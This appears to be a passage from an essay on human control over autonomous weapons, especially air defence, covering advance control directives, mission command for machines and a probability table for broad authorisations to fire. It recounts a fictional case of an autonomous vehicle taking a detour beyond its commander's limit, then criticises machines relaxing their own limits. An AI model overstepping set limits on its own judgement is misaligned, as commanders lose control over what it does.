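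Bode and Watts's best evidence that human control can become nominal comes from US law. They write that since 1987 the law has barred ballistic missile defences such as Patriot from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". This is an important exception to the general US practice of leaving the matter to policy and commanders. But the law never defined an affirmative human decision, and Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot, thought it had made very little difference. In his view, having "a warm body" at the control station was almost enough to satisfy it.

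Bode and Watts argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, to know what is happening around them, and to be able to question the machine's output and abort. They want international law to impose these conditions on every weapon.

An operator can learn in a classroom, months before a raid, how the system works. Situational awareness has to be current, but the operator can have it before the missile appears. Only questioning the system's label for a particular target has to happen within the veto window, and one second is too short for that.

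The accidents give weaker support to the claim that speed is to blame. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had roughly as long to decide as the supervisor in the 62-second example, and the captain of the *Vincennes* had more than three times as long. The Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic, and the *Vincennes* crew misread good data. Having a minute or more did not guarantee a sound decision in either case, though it might have been enough with better information.

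Bode and Watts also think that governments have come to treat a much-reduced human role as normal through everyday use. They note that campaigners and researchers often treat air defences as unproblematic because the systems work within tight limits, fire mostly at munitions and allow an override. A simpler explanation is that governments accept automatic fire because missiles are fast. Both explanations could be true, and Bode and Watts have good reason to worry about what comes next. A government could use the Geneva experts' phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to defend almost any established practice as appropriate to its context.

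### Can people exercise control in advance?

Other researchers think the participants in this dispute are looking for control in the wrong place. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, treats the decision to fire as the end of a long process. In air defence, people have already chosen the battery's position, the area it protects, its rules of engagement and the conditions for automatic fire. Wood and colleagues lend this view some support, writing that the context and limits of a system's use usually matter more than the system itself in judging whether that use is permissible.

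Bode and Watts accept that such limits matter, but they think the interaction between person and machine at the moment of use is decisive. They point out that air defences already have limits on where, when and against what they fire, and that these limits have failed.

The most detailed proposal for control in advance is in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system. Devitt compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

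The commander would first work through possible engagements in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators. The simulation would slow fast engagements down so that people could examine each decision. At a tenth of normal speed, the 12 seconds in the worked example would last two minutes. The directive would then record what the system may do and in what conditions, the legal duties that apply, the risks, and who is responsible. In operation, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and keep records for review.

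Devitt argues that the signature counts only if the commander chooses freely, knows the relevant facts and is capable of judging them. A commander who was given only part of the information because somebody wanted a particular answer would not be morally responsible for what followed. Ticking boxes would not be enough either. In medicine, a directive carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it with experts repeatedly rather than once.

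Devitt acknowledges that the comparison also raises an objection. Advance care directives have had some successes, but much evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody planned for. She replies that designers can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions and that it won't depart from the agreement. This reply is only partly convincing, because even if the launcher follows the directive, the enemy can change tactics and an airline can change its route.

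Unlike a patient, who mainly accepts risks to their own body, a commander accepts risks to pilots and passengers who have not agreed to them. This is a reason to demand more care from the commander, but it does not make advance decisions impossible. Aegis crews already do much of what Devitt proposes when they write and test their conditions before a deployment, which suggests the idea is practical, at least for a ship with an experienced captain and a fairly narrow task.

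### From control to command

In a second paper with the main title *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further and propose replacing the word "control" altogether. They argue that direct control loses the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would instead extend "mission command" so that subordinates could include machines. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out.

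Mission command gives the machine more freedom than Devitt's directive does. Her system carries out actions that somebody has authorised for particular scenarios. Under mission command, the system is expected to show "disciplined initiative", finding its own way to serve the commander's intent.

In the paper's fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails because it is in a communications dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

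Most people would probably want the vehicle to do this, because the soldier needs surgery and waiting beside a tree would help nobody. But suppose a battery is allowed to fire automatically within 8 km of a base, its link fails, and it fires at something 11 km away because its purpose is to protect the base. If the object was an airliner, the commander's later approval or disapproval makes no difference to the passengers. If the machine may relax a limit when it judges the mission requires it, that limit doesn't restrict the machine's authority in the ordinary sense.

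Hepworth and colleagues also concede that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines as it does to people. They report mixed answers on whether machines can meet several other principles, including shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative. These qualities persuade commanders to give human subordinates so much freedom.

Their case against "control" is also easier because they define it as direct oversight of the system and the ability to intervene. Article 36's definition also covers safeguards before and after use, and the Delft account may not require intervention. Mission command could still be useful for a vehicle carrying casualties or supplies. The stricter directive is a better model for a missile battery, which needs very little initiative and whose mistakes can't be undone.

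### Does speed require full autonomy?

The 2026 US targeting doctrine suggests that speed may require completely autonomous systems. Devitt reports that defence companies now advocate "kill chain acceleration", which means moving from detection to attack faster than human thought would allow.

The argument conflates two kinds of speed. When a missile is incoming, the ship has a fixed deadline of about 25 seconds before the missile reaches the intercept point. An army that wants to attack faster than its enemy is seeking an advantage, and it can often take another minute. In the evacuation example, the vehicle had to act alone because its radio link failed, and speed had little to do with it. The deadline argument is strong for missile defence but gives very little support to autonomous attacks whose timing the attacker chooses.

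Even against missiles, people can keep some control. The deadline can rule out approving each shot, and sometimes a useful veto, but the captain can still limit automatic fire to one bearing and half an hour, and switch it off when the raid ends. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Book Review*, a recent book on unsupervised weapons finds that the lack of supervision would prevent militaries from using them in line with legal and operational expectations, even if engineers could build them. The reviewer fairly objects that the book concentrates on speculative weapons with humans out of the loop, and so gives less attention to the supervised systems that armed forces are adopting.

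Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, makes his exception for the sky and the open ocean because relatively little there can confuse a sensor. In a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. People judge this from context and behaviour, while a computer compares the image with statistical patterns. He criticises Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and others for treating such gaps as temporary problems that more data and computing power will solve. He wants AI to inform soldiers, and says it might have flagged the contradictions he missed in 2009, but he would leave the decision to kill with a person.

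This distinction is sensible for missile defence, as long as commanders apply it to the actual traffic in the airspace they are defending. The airspace over the Gulf was crowded in 1988 and in 2003, and the airspace around an airbase next to a civilian airport is crowded every day.

In the worked example, the missile that leaves the least time is also the easiest to recognise from its speed and height, while a slow object is more ambiguous but usually leaves more time to look. This pattern fails when the radar reports a false track, because the measurements are then wrong. It also fails for a large group of small drones. Fifty drones detected at 8 km would leave less than a second for each, and a sensor might not be able to tell them from harmless ones.

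### When is an authorisation too broad?

If the captain can't judge each shot, human control depends more on the decision made beforehand. That decision can be too vague, such as an order to "defend the base" that leaves the software to choose the targets. Even a precise order can become too broad if it stays in force too long.

Suppose a captain authorises automatic fire at anything that meets a written description. In an invented example, a friendly or civilian aircraft meets that description by chance once every 50 hours on average. If these events are independent and equally likely at any time, the probability of at least one during *T* hours is

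> 1 − e^(−*T*/50)

| Length of the authorisation | Chance that a friendly or civilian aircraft fits the description |
| --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 1% |
| 8 hours | 15% |
| 24 hours | 38% |
| 7 days | 97% |

The wording is the same in every row, but in the first row the captain has made a decision about an expected raid and accepted a small risk. In the last row, the captain has almost certainly authorised fire on an aircraft that should be spared, without knowing which one or when.

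A captain can make a real decision even when the risk is high. One who knows that the chance is 38 percent might still accept it if the ship would otherwise probably sink, and that is a decision whether it is terrible or justified. A captain who has never asked what else might fit the description has decided much less, even if the true chance is 1 percent. Devitt's condition about knowledge distinguishes these two cases.

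The crew can estimate the rate by running the conditions with the weapons disabled, as Aegis crews do when they arrive in a new region. If nothing friendly or civilian fits the description for 50 hours, they can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 50 hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one such match would be 3 percent over 30 minutes and 76 percent over a day, so the test gives decent support to a short authorisation but very little to a long one.

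If the person giving an authorisation can't say, even roughly, which other objects might fit it and how often, it is therefore too broad to count as a decision about what the weapon hits. An authorisation can also stop counting later if the airline moves its route or an engineer retrains the classifier, because the captain's estimate may no longer describe what the system will do. Somebody with authority then has to decide again. A machine that can relax its own limits raises the same problem, because the captain can't know in advance how far it will relax them.

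By this standard, a captain who activates tested conditions for half an hour during an expected attack has made a real decision about automatic fire. A month-long order to shoot at whatever the software classifies as a drone would not meet it, unless the base had very good evidence about the software's mistakes and kept checking it. *Warfare* tentatively suggests blaming whoever chose to use the weapon. That is easier to accept for the captain than for the commander who gave the month-long order, who may have had no idea what it covered, although failing to find out can also be a fault.

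When a faster threat shortens the veto window, the authorisation should be narrower, with a shorter time limit and fewer kinds of target. With 62 seconds and a separate source of information, a supervisor can catch some of the objects that fit the target description by mistake. With one second, the supervisor will catch almost none of them, so the description has to exclude them beforehand.

No simple limit on speed or height separates a hostile small drone from a farmer's. A base commander can sometimes reduce the risk of confusion by grounding the base's own drones and helicopters and closing the nearby airspace for, say, ten minutes, so that far fewer friendly or civilian aircraft can fit the target description. This takes preparation and may be impossible beside a busy airport or over a town. A medical helicopter may also miss the closure warning, so a supervisor still needs a way to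 stop the guns.
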